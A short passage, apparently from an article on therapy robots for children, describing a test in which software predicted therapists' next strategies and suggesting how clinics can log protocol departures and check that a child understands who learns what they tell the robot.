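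In the test by Lai's team, the software read recordings of real sessions and chose the therapist's next strategy, such as giving an instruction, helping or praising. It agreed with the therapist nearly 80 per cent of the time. The agreement rate could be used to measure departures from a protocol, but the disagreements may include both mistakes and reasonable alternatives. If the robot stops because a child is crying, the clinic should record that the robot departed from the exercise plan but followed the rule on refusals.

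An adult could test a child's understanding by showing him photographs of his mother, clinician and teacher and asking, "If you tell the robot you hate this game, who will know?" The adult should then ask who will know if he tells the robot that somebody is hitting him. The clinic should ask again a few weeks later and explain the rule differently if he has forgotten it.
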